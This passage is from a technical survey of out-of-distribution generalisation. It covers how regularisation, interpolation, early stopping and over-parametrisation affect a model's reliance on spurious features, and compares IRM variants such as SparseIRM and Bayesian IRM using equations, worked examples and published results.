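$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \geq C\Big(1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}\Big)$$

For a fixed problem, an interpolating classifier with a small enough margin might therefore escape this result. In the numerical case above, with $r_s = 2r_c$, this becomes possible at margins below about 1/240. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a classifier, because logistic loss and the IRMv1 penalty both push towards large margins.

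### Stable classifiers and over-parametrisation

A recent result seems to favour the opposite advice. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, argue that robust classifiers need many parameters. They define the stability of a classifier $f$ as the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\inf\{\|x - z\| : f(z) \neq f(x)\}\big]$$

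They proved that if a classifier's training error is well below the lowest error that any model in its class can achieve on new data, its stability is at most $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, up to constants and a term that is small in high dimensions. Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of examples and $d$ the input dimension. A classifier with about as many parameters as examples must therefore be unstable if it interpolates the training data. Fitting the data closely while remaining stable requires about $nd$ parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, wider networks were more stable among those with at least 99% training accuracy.

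This result does not contradict Wald and colleagues, because it concerns test data from the same distribution as the training data. Von Berg and colleagues state that they give no explicit bounds for other distributions, and they cite negative results for that case by Sagawa and colleagues and by Wald and colleagues.

A classifier can be stable and still rely on a spurious feature. Take the two-environment model with $r_c = 1$, $r_s = 2$ and very little noise. With the rule $w = \mu_c$, inputs lie about 1 from the decision boundary in every environment. With $w = \mu_c + \mu_s$, they lie about 2.2 from it when $\theta = 1$, so this rule is more than twice as stable on data from that environment. When $\theta = -1$, inputs lie about 1.3 from the boundary on the wrong side, and nearly every prediction is wrong. Distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest disturbance that can change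 a prediction, but reversing the correlation shifts inputs a long way in one particular direction.

The bound also applies only to classifiers that fit their training data better than any model in the class can fit new data. It does not cover a classifier whose training error stops at the noise level. The result therefore shows what stability requires if a classifier interpolates, but it does not show that classifiers should interpolate.

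Extra parameters may not make interpolation harmless, even when disturbances are small. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies models that estimate a smooth function while an adversary slightly alters the inputs. An estimator that fits the data too closely cannot achieve the optimal rate of error, however many parameters it has, whereas the best estimator with a looser fit does.

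## Does regularisation favour the spurious feature?

The arguments for invariance and for limiting the fit seem to conflict on regularisation. In Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue, scarce data make regularisation necessary, and this leads the model to use the green texture instead of the cow. Yet Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of their over-parametrised models.

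Part of the explanation is that regularisation can either break ties between exact fits, as a vanishing ridge penalty does, or limit the fit, as a strong penalty does. Irma's example with weights of $10^6$ and $10^{-6}$ concerns tie-breaking, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' improvement came from limiting the fit.

A strong penalty also keeps weights small, so this distinction doesn't settle whether regularisation favours the spurious feature. The penalty can push a model towards that feature or away from it, depending on the data and the loss.

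### How the spurious feature saves norm

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that tie-breaking can favour the spurious feature even in tasks that look easy. Earlier explanations relied on something that made the task hard. The spurious feature in Irma's example has enormous values, and the core feature in Sagawa and colleagues' model is noisy. Nagarajan and colleagues excluded such difficulties with five conditions:

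- The core features predict the label perfectly in every environment.
- The core features have the same distribution in every environment.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core features.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, like a green or a yellow background.
- The model receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs.

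The simplest dataset of this kind has one core feature equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and a background that usually agrees with the label. Its only distinct points are the four corners of a rectangle. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the background here, however strongly it correlates with the label, because tilting the boundary would bring two of the corners closer to it.

Images behave differently because fitting more of them takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues passed MNIST digits through enough random features for a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They found the smallest weights that fitted all the training examples with a margin of 1. The norm of these weights grew with the number of examples, and CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. They suspect, but haven't proved, that this happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult images.

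The spurious feature is useful because the norm needed to fit examples with the core features grows with their number, much as the norm needed to memorise examples did in Sagawa and colleagues' model. A classifier that uses the background for the majority needs the core features mainly for the minority, and fitting those few examples takes much less norm than fitting them all.

Let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that fit the minority with a margin of 1, and $w_{\text{all}}$ the smallest that fit everything. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their norms a geometric skew. For a background with values $\pm1$, and leaving out some small correction terms, they proved that its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

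$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

As the minority disappears, $\rho$ goes to zero and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background then changes an example's score by about 2, which is more than enough to cancel a margin of 1. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight to zero. The bounds are meant to show the trend and are not tight, and the lower bound is positive only when $\rho$ is below a quarter.

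On the MNIST task, the classifier's accuracy under a reversed background fell steadily as the training correlation increased. Nagarajan and colleagues also argue that the geometry explains some failures of deep networks. In one test, they tinted most cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, with no relation between tint and label. A ResNet still lost at least 20% in accuracy when all the test pictures were green. They attribute the loss to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

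### A numerical example

Suppose there are ten training images with labels $+1$ or $-1$, and the model is linear. Its inputs are:

- A core feature, equal to one third of the label in every image.
- The background, equal to the label in nine images and to its opposite in the tenth.
- One "quirk" per image, such as a scratch, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all the others.

The quirks stand for the detail that lets a large model memorise individual examples. A weight of 3 on the core feature alone fits every image, with a squared norm of 9. Using both the core feature and the quirks, but not the background, reduces the squared norm to $n/(1+n/9)$ for $n$ images. This is 0.9 for one image, 4.7 for ten and 8.3 for a hundred, so the norm grows with the number of images, as it did on MNIST.

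If the model also uses the background, the squared norm for ten images drops from 4.7 to 2.9. In this minimum-norm solution, the core feature contributes 0.32 towards the correct label in every image. In each of the nine majority images, the background contributes 0.50 and the quirk contributes the remaining 0.19. In the tenth image, the background contributes −0.50, so the quirk must contribute 1.18.

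A new image has a new quirk, and the model gives that quirk no weight. If the image has an unusual background, its score is $0.32 - 0.50 = -0.18$ and the model gets the label wrong, even though it fitted the training image of the same kind exactly.

More data would fix this. With 100 images in the same proportions, the core feature contributes 0.80 and the background 0.16, so the model classifies both kinds of image correctly. Memorising the ten unusual images requires a weight on each one's quirk, while a single weight on the core feature works for all 100.

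The next table shows what happens when a ridge penalty limits the fit to the original ten images. The model minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the squared norm. The reweighted version counts the error on the unusual image nine times, so both kinds of image have equal total weight.

| $\lambda$ | ERM, core | ERM, background | Reweighted, core | Reweighted, background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
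| close to 0 | 0.317 | 0.497 | 0.317 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.529 | 0.273 | 0.409 |
| 9 | 0.070 | 0.372 | 0.129 | 0.145 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.248 | 0.075 | 0.063 |

The model misclassifies new images with unusual backgrounds whenever the background contributes more than the core feature. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, reweighting has no effect. Under ERM, a stronger penalty raises the ratio of the background's contribution to the core feature's from 1.6 to 6.1. With reweighting, a stronger penalty lowers this ratio, and at $\lambda = 20$ the core feature contributes more. All the scores are small at that penalty, but classification depends only on their signs.

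In this example, limiting the fit helps only because it lets the reweighting take effect. This may also be why it helped Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted models.

The small size of the core feature also matters. If it equalled the label rather than a third of it, the minimum-norm solution for ten images would have contributions of 0.81 from the core feature and 0.14 from the background. The model would still use the background a little, but it would classify new images of both kinds correctly.

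### Stopping gradient descent early

Early stopping also limits the fit, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that it has a separate effect, which they call a statistical skew. This effect appears even in the four-point dataset, where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background.

Let $p$ be the fraction of training examples whose background agrees with the label, and $t$ the training time. For continuous gradient descent from zero with an exponential loss, and a background of $\pm1$, the weights have an exact formula:

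$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

The ratio $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{core}}$ goes to zero, but very slowly when the correlation is strong:

| Training time $t$ | Ratio at $p = 0.6$ | Ratio at $p = 0.95$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.624 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.241 |
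| 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.113 |

At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps move the weights towards the average of label times input. The background component of that average is $2p-1$, or 0.9 when $p = 0.95$. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the ratio decreases only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

The background never outweighs the core feature in this dataset, so the classifier gets all four points right at every time $t$. It can make errors if the background feature takes larger values at test. At $t = 100$ and $p = 0.95$, a value 2.7 times as large as in training would reverse the prediction.

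To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove the geometric skew. They made two copies of every training image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, since it depends only on which points are present. The networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stopping early is therefore risky when the groups are unbalanced and the loss does not correct for the imbalance.

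### The ridge strength that predicts best

Ridge regression allows a more exact answer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* divides each input into a core part $x_c$ and a spurious part $x_s$, with $d$ numbers each. The label $y$ is a linear function of $x_c$ plus noise. The spurious part correlates with the core part but adds no information once one knows $x_c$. The paper measures reliance on it by

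$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_c, x_s),\; y\big)$$

where $\tilde x_c$ is the core part of an unrelated example. For instance, one could take a picture of a boat, keep the blue background and replace the boat with a truck. If the model's output still correlates with the label "boat", the background must be responsible. A model that ignores $x_s$ has $\mathcal{C} = 0$.

$\mathcal{C}$ also limits accuracy on such recombined inputs. If the outputs and the noiseless labels both have mean zero and variance one, the mean squared error is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$, which is 0.27 when $\mathcal{C} = 0.5$.

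With more examples than inputs and no penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average. The least-squares solution equals the true weights plus an error from the label noise, and this noise has nothing to do with the background. A ridge penalty changes this. The simplest case has one core and one spurious input, each with variance 1, a correlation of $\alpha$ between them, and unlimited data. The paper's formula then reduces to

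$$\mathcal{C}(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha^2\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$, $\mathcal{C}$ starts at zero, reaches 0.11 at $\lambda = 0.1$, peaks at 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and falls to 0.05 at $\lambda = 10$. It rises because splitting a prediction between two correlated inputs requires a smaller weight norm than using only one. It then falls because the penalty shrinks every weight, including the one on the background.

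For finite data, a larger effective strength $\tau$ takes the place of $\lambda$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, $\tau$ solves

$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)$$

One of the paper's upper bounds on $\mathcal{C}$ shows which properties of the features matter. It is proportional to

$$\tau \cdot \frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_s) - \lambda_{\min}(S)}{\lambda_{\min}(S)}$$

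Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix, and $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance of the spurious part. For Gaussian data, $S$ is the covariance of the spurious part given the core part. The bound is large if the background varies mostly in a few directions, or if the core part almost determines the background.

Validation on data from the training distribution is meant to find the $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss. The paper proves that $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising with $\lambda$ at this point, assuming that the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that there are many more examples than inputs. A somewhat weaker penalty would then reduce the reliance on the background but predict less well on data that resemble the training set. If each core input has a correlation of 0.8 with its own spurious input, all inputs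 have variance 1, and the label noise has variance 0.25, the sufficient condition in the proof requires about 140 examples per input.

That is far from scarce data, but the condition is probably stricter than necessary. The same pattern appears in simulations with 800 inputs and, by default, 2,000 examples, and on a coloured version of MNIST with only zeros and ones. In both cases, at $\lambda$ around 0.1, the test loss was falling while $\mathcal{C}$ was rising.

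### Over-parametrisation as hidden ridge regularisation

The two-input formula makes it look as if removing the penalty would remove the problem. This fails for over-parametrised models. The paper shows why with a random-features model, which passes the input through $p$ fixed random units and trains only the weights on their outputs. If $p$ is much larger than $n$, the model's predictions on new inputs are almost the same as those of linear ridge regression with the strength

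$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

where $\mu_1^2$ measures the linear part of the units' activation function and $\tilde\mu^2$ the non-linear part. (The activation function turns a unit's input into its output.) The first term remains when $\lambda = 0$. The model then fits every training example, yet on new data it behaves like a linear model that has a ridge penalty and does not interpolate.

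The non-linear part of the features plays the same role as the quirks in the ten-image example. It lets the model fit whatever the linear part has not fitted on each training example, while hardly changing its predictions on other inputs.

This supports Irma's suspicion about small datasets. The first term is proportional to $1/n$, so halving the number of examples doubles the hidden penalty. This increases reliance on the spurious feature, unless $\tilde\lambda$ is already past the point where $\mathcal{C}$ peaks. The theorem covers only random features, with $n$ growing in proportion to $d$, not networks that learn their features.

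The paper tested the prediction by changing the activation function. With the common tanh activation, $\tilde\lambda$ is about 0.05 at $\lambda = 0$ and $\mathcal{C}$ was clearly positive, whereas with an almost linear activation $\tilde\lambda$ is about 0.005 and $\mathcal{C}$ was close to zero. Two-layer networks with trained features also had a substantial $\mathcal{C}$ with little or no explicit penalty, on both the coloured digits and CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks.

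Another experiment made the backgrounds of the boat and truck pictures harder to learn by treating the middle 22 by 22 pixels as the core part and adding increasing amounts of random noise to the rest. The noise reduced the share of the background's variance in its strongest direction, and $\mathcal{C}$ fell, consistent with the bound. The loss on pictures with exchanged backgrounds fell along with $\mathcal{C}$, but the loss rose on ordinary test pictures, where boats still appeared on water and the simple background had been useful.

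### When regularisation reduces spurious reliance

In the model above, the unpenalised solution is correct on average, so a small penalty can only move it away from the core rule. In the example with the dose and the gauge, however, the best predictor on the training data relies on the gauge. With unlimited data from the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 10$ raises the weight on the dose from 0.09 to 0.21 and lowers the weight on the gauge from 0.91 to 0.58. This reduces the ratio of the gauge's weight to the dose's from 10 to 2.7, but no ridge penalty can bring it below 2.

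Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, studied a related problem called confounding, where a hidden common cause affects both the inputs and the label. Suppose the label is $Y = X a + E$, where $a$ contains the causal effects of the inputs and the hidden cause makes $E$ correlate with $X$. Least squares then converges to

$$\tilde a = a + \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XE}$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\Sigma_{XE}$ their covariance with $E$. The extra term is spurious because it disappears if someone sets the inputs by intervention, which breaks their link with the hidden cause.

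A small sample without confounding produces an error of the same form, since $X$ and $E$ then correlate by chance. Janzing described a model in which the two errors have the same distribution. Ridge and lasso (which penalises the sum of the absolute weights) can therefore reduce the confounding error just as they reduce overfitting, so the penalty is worth keeping even with unlimited data. Janzing asks anyone who quotes this result to include its strong assumptions. The model is linear with many hidden causes, which act on the label in a random direction unrelated to the causal effects.

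Cross-validation chooses the wrong regularisation strength for this purpose, because the confounding is also present in the held-out data. In simulations with 30 inputs, Janzing compared it with a method that first estimates the strength of the confounding. A run counted as a success if the squared error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.05 lower than that of both unpenalised regression and a model with all weights at zero. It counted as a failure if the error was at least 0.05 higher than that of either one.

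| Data | Choice of ridge strength | Successes | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No confounding, 50 examples | Cross-validation | 65% | 21% |
| No confounding, 50 examples | Estimated confounding | 63% | 11% |
| Confounding, 1,000 examples | Cross-validation | 8% | 56% |
| Confounding, 1,000 examples | Estimated confounding | 69% | 8% |

With plenty of data, cross-validation selected little regularisation, which left most of the confounding in place. The evidence from real data is more limited. Janzing created confounding in a dataset of wine ratings by leaving out the alcohol content, which correlates with other ingredients. The error was about 0.8 without a penalty, 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso. On data from an optical device with known causal effects, the method clearly improved three of twelve cases and made none worse.

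Chennuru Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out when regularisation helps in a more general version of this model. Let $\beta$ be the causal weights and $\tilde\beta$ the weights that predict best on the training distribution. They define the confounding strength as

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{\langle \beta, \tilde\beta\rangle}{\|\tilde\beta\|^2}$$

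With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, ridge regression gives $\tilde\beta/(1+\lambda)$. If $\zeta < 1$, this is closest to $\beta$ when $\lambda = \zeta/(1-\zeta)$.

| Causal weight | Best predictive weight | $\zeta$ | Best $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | infinite |

The weight needs to shrink if confounding exaggerates the causal effect, but if confounding hides part of the effect, the weight needs to grow, which requires a negative penalty. In the last row, confounding reverses the sign, and always predicting zero is better than anything one could learn from the data.

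For finite samples, they proved that the best strength for causal prediction is above the best one for ordinary prediction when $\zeta$ is positive, below it when $\zeta$ is negative, and equal to it when $\zeta$ is zero. The result assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and numbers of inputs and examples that grow in proportion. If $\gamma$ is the number of inputs per example and SNR is the squared length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by the noise variance, an exact fit is best only when

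$$-\zeta \cdot \mathrm{SNR} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\max(1,\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With two inputs per example and an SNR of 5, $\zeta$ would have to be −0.8 or lower. When $\zeta$ is positive, some explicit regularisation always beats the minimum-norm solution. At the same SNR, an over-parametrised minimum-norm solution can beat a constant prediction of zero only if $\zeta$ is below 0.4.

Researchers in causal inference often assume that the causal effects and the confounding arise independently. In high dimensions this makes the two sets of weights nearly perpendicular and puts $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues consider this the most relevant case in practice, and it favours stronger regularisation. Unlike the reweighting in the ten-image example, this benefit doesn't require group labels.

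### What decides the direction, and how to measure it

When data are plentiful, the effect of regularisation depends on whether the best predictor on the training distribution is the core rule. If it is, a small ridge penalty adds reliance on correlated spurious inputs. If the best predictor already relies on a spurious relation, a penalty can reduce that reliance. When the model can fit every training example, the effect is determined by how much the spurious feature reduces the norm needed for that fit, which depends on the size of the minority and the relative strength of the features.

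Someone with group labels can estimate how much the spurious feature reduces the norm needed for an exact fit. They can remove that feature from a fixed set of features, fit one linear classifier to the minority alone and another to the whole training set, and divide the first norm by the second. If the ratio is well below 1, an exact fit will probably use the spurious feature. If it is close to 1 but a network still relies on that feature, unbalanced groups and early stopping are likely causes, which can be checked by balancing the loss or training for longer.

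If backgrounds can be swapped between images, one can measure $\mathcal{C}$ directly at several ridge strengths and see whether it rises or falls. When the data come from only one environment and the features cannot be separated, Janzing's method estimates confounding from the regression weights and the covariance matrix of the inputs. In his model, strong confounding concentrates the weights in directions where the inputs vary little. But the estimate depends on how one scales the inputs, and there is often no obvious choice of scale.

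The most direct test is to measure the error in a held-out environment where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed, and plot it against $\lambda$. Validation data from the training distribution can't replace this, because tuning $\lambda$ on them gives too strong a penalty in the model with separate core and spurious inputs and too weak a penalty under Janzing's confounding, and we can't tell from the validation loss which case applies.

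## Can the penalty be made to work in large networks?

Small networks get stuck at poor solutions more often than large ones, but IRM overfits in large networks. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured both effects on Colored MNIST. Under IRMv1, test accuracy rose from 59.8% with 64 units per hidden layer to 68.5% with 160, then fell to 60.2% with 640. With 20,000 training images instead of 50,000, accuracy fell from 62.4% at 160 units to 36.8% at 640. Networks trained by ERM on images without the colour kept improving with size.

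Most proposed remedies keep the large network and either restrict what it can use or alter the penalty.

### Limiting the features in use

Zhou and colleagues explain the overfitting with a linear model that has core features, spurious features and features of pure noise. A mask of zeros and ones sets which features the model may use. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all of them can fit the training data exactly, and the penalty vanishes. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, the objective can reach zero even when the mask excludes every core feature, however much the environments differ.

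Their method, SparseIRM, limits the size of the mask. If $L(w, m)$ is the IRM objective for a model with weights $w$ and mask $m$, the problem is

$$\min_{w,\,m} L(w, m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i \in \{0,1\}, \;\; \sum_i m_i \le K$$

In a neural network the mask switches individual weights on and off. Trying every mask would take too long, so SparseIRM gives each weight a probability of being on and trains the probabilities together with the weights.

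To see why a limit helps, suppose there are 1,000 examples. A thousand noise features can fit any set of labels exactly. A single noise feature explains very little by chance. The best of 10,000 explains about 1.6% of the variance in the labels, and the best of a million about 2.5%. This is why, in Zhou and colleagues' theorem for the linear model, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The limit does not itself reject spurious features, which predict the labels well. It keeps the training error above zero, and the penalty can then reject them. (The theorem sets $K$ to the number of core features, which nobody knows in practice. In the experiments SparseIRM kept half the weights.)

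The limit applies throughout training. An earlier method trained the whole network before pruning it, by which time the network may already have lost core features. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST with 20,000 training images.

| Method | 160 units | 390 units | 640 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | 62.4% | 47.3% | 36.8% |
| IRMv1, pruned after training | 65.0% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
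| SparseIRM | 65.9% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| ERM without the colour | 67.3% | 70.0% | 71.6% |

Sparsity did little without the penalty. With 640 units and 50,000 images, it raised ERM's accuracy from 22.6% to 23.5%. In the same setting, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to predict the colour from each model's internal features. It was right 89% of the time with IRMv1's features and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with SparseIRM's.

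Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found a mistake in the proof of the theorem. The proof omits a term because it relies on an equality that is generally false for finite samples. Their corrected version keeps the logarithm but multiplies it by a polynomial in the number of core features. They also point out that the theorem is about selecting features, whereas SparseIRM removes weights inside the network and leaves a last layer that can use every feature. Their method acts on the last layer, keeping the largest weights after each gradient step and setting the rest to zero.

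SparseIRM was rerun on two datasets. The first is a ten-class version of Colored MNIST. Each image in the second combines a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is the core feature, with an MNIST digit, which is the spurious one.

| Method | Ten-class Colored MNIST | CIFAR-10 with MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| IRMv1 | 58.9% | 52.9% |
| SparseIRM | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| Du and Banerjee's method | 63.0% | 62.4% |
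| ERM without the spurious feature | 71.4% | 77.9% |

SparseIRM therefore also outperforms IRMv1 in an independent test, but by a smaller margin. The margin on the combined pictures was 4.4 points, compared with 12.6 in the original paper, though Du and Banerjee kept 88% of the weights for those pictures instead of half.

The training accuracies are harder to reconcile with the explanation that sparsity prevents memorising. In the original experiments on ten-class Colored MNIST, which had 20% label noise, the widest SparseIRM network reached 79% training accuracy and IRMv1 reached 90%, as the explanation would predict. In the rerun, however, SparseIRM reached 92% and IRMv1 71%, so the sparser network fitted its training data more closely and still did better on the test data.

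### A distribution over classifiers

Bayesian IRM leaves the size of the network alone and changes what the penalty compares. IRMv1 checks a single fitted classifier. Lin replaces it with a posterior, a probability distribution over classifiers given the data. Let $q$ be the posterior given the data from all the environments, $q^e$ the posterior given only the data from environment $e$, and $L^e$ the negative log-likelihood of that environment's data. The representation $\Phi$ then minimises

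$$\sum_{e} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\, L^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\, L^e(w \circ \Phi) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q^e}\, L^e(w \circ \Phi)\big) \Big]$$

The term multiplied by $\lambda$ is large when training on an environment's own data gives a much better classifier for that environment than training on the pooled data.

A small example shows why this can persist despite an exact fit. Suppose each of two environments supplies one image with label 1, and each image has its own quirk, as in the ten-image example. The representation keeps either the quirks alone, the quirks and a core feature equal to 1 in both images, or the quirks and a background feature equal to 1 in one image and −1 in the other. In all three cases, a single classifier fits both images exactly and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The table shows the expected squared error on each image when every weight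 has a standard normal prior and the labels have noise of variance 1.

| Kept besides the quirks | Under $q^e$ | Under $q$ | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Core feature | 0.78 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| Background | 0.78 | 0.88 | +0.10 |

The penalty is proportional to the difference. Data from the other environment improve the estimate of the weight on the core feature, but they are misleading about the background.

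This protection would fail if the representation itself memorised the labels and passed nothing else to the classifier, because the same classifier would then be best in every environment and there would be nothing to penalise. Computing an exact posterior for each environment would be slow, so in practice Lin obtains the mean of $q^e$ by moving the mean of $q$ one gradient step on that environment's data. The penalty is then roughly a squared gradient averaged over classifiers distributed around the fitted one, and it stays positive even if the fitted classifier makes no errors. Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 for a small network and 1.1 times as long for a ResNet-18.

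Lin varied the number of Colored MNIST training images for a network with 390 units per hidden layer, with these test accuracies:

| Method | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| V-REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| ERM without the colour | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

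Bayesian IRM was only slightly ahead with the full dataset, but with 10,000 images it was more than 20 points ahead of V-REx and within a point of the network trained without colour. It was also less sensitive to width. Increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 units, again with 10,000 images, reduced V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4% and Bayesian IRM's from 67.4% to 63.5%.

Could stronger ordinary regularisation have done the same job? Lin tried this for IRMv1 with 10,000 images:

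| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | none | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | 66.7% | 66.4% |

Adding early stopping brought the best IRMv1 result to only 50.7%. Bayesian IRM and IRMv1 with a weight decay of 0.01 fit the training data about equally closely, but their test accuracies differ by almost 17 points. So how the fit is limited also matters. A general penalty on weights also makes the digit's shape harder to learn.

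Scarce data also hurt IRMv1 when the model cannot fit the training data exactly. On an artificial regression problem with two core and two spurious inputs, IRMv1's test error rose from 2.2 to 13.8 as the sample shrank from 5,000 to 500, while Bayesian IRM's rose from 1.8 to 3.9. A linear model with four inputs can't memorise 500 noisy labels, so IRMv1's error probably rose because noise in the smaller sample obscures the differences between environments.

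### Adding an information bottleneck

Another addition to IRM comes from Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021). As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* describes it, their method applies the information bottleneck principle to the representation. According to this principle, a representation should keep no more information about the input than the prediction requires. In outline, the objective gains a term for the entropy $H$ of the representation:

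$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \beta\, H^e(\Phi) \Big]$$

The bottleneck addresses a failure that an invariance constraint cannot prevent even with unlimited data. Suppose the core feature $c$ equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and a nuisance feature $s$ is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ at random, regardless of the label, in every training environment. One classifier takes the sign of $c$ and another the sign of $c + s$. Both are always right in training, so if the loss only counts errors, both are optimal in every environment and neither ERM nor the IRM constraint favours one over the other. But if $s$ grows to $\pm 3$ at test, the sign of $c + s$ is wrong half the time. The bottleneck correctly selects the first classifier, because $c$ takes two values (one bit of entropy) and $c + s$ takes four (two bits).

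Without the invariance constraint, a bottleneck could easily select the wrong feature. A background with two values has less entropy than a shape with many, so if both predict the label, the bottleneck selects for the background. The invariance constraint must then exclude the background, but it can't once the model interpolates. Under squared loss, all models that fit the training set exactly give the same outputs on it, so their outputs have the same entropy there. A bottleneck on the final output therefore can't distinguish between these models either, and would have to act on an earlier layer.

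### The strength and timing of the penalty

All these objectives still need a value for $\lambda$, and Colored MNIST shows how narrow the choice can be. A rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a loss of 0.56 and no IRMv1 penalty. A rule that predicts from colour, with the confidence that minimises its penalised loss, has a loss of about 0.42 before the penalty is added. The shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.5.

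A large penalty weight $\lambda$ hinders learning at the start of training, when the outputs and the penalty are both near zero. As a network that uses shape grows more confident, its penalty rises, then returns to zero at 75% confidence. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16, the total objective also rises along this path, so gradient descent would stop early. At the original experiment's weight of 91,257, the objective rises by about 370 before it falls, and ends only 0.13 below where it started. A network trained at that weight from the first step could hardly learn anything this way.

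Running ERM first, or IRMv1 with a very small weight, gets the network past this point before the penalty becomes strong. But the warm-up can be too long. Lin trained networks by ERM on 10,000 and 20,000 Colored MNIST images and recorded the V-REx penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use colour, then fell towards zero as they memorised the labels. At the end of training, changing the colour could still alter the prediction for 60% to 70% of the test images. The penalty approached zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer images.

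A schedule tuned on a small network with plenty of data may therefore start the penalty too late for a large network with little data. This fits the earlier finding that IRMv1's results on Colored MNIST depend on when the penalty weight jumps.

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) argues that the usual training procedure leads to sub-optimal solutions, and recommends small batches. It also introduces BLOC-IRM, which treats IRM as two nested optimisation problems and constrains the environments to agree on a classifier. The paper reports that BLOC-IRM improved on all the baselines across seven datasets.

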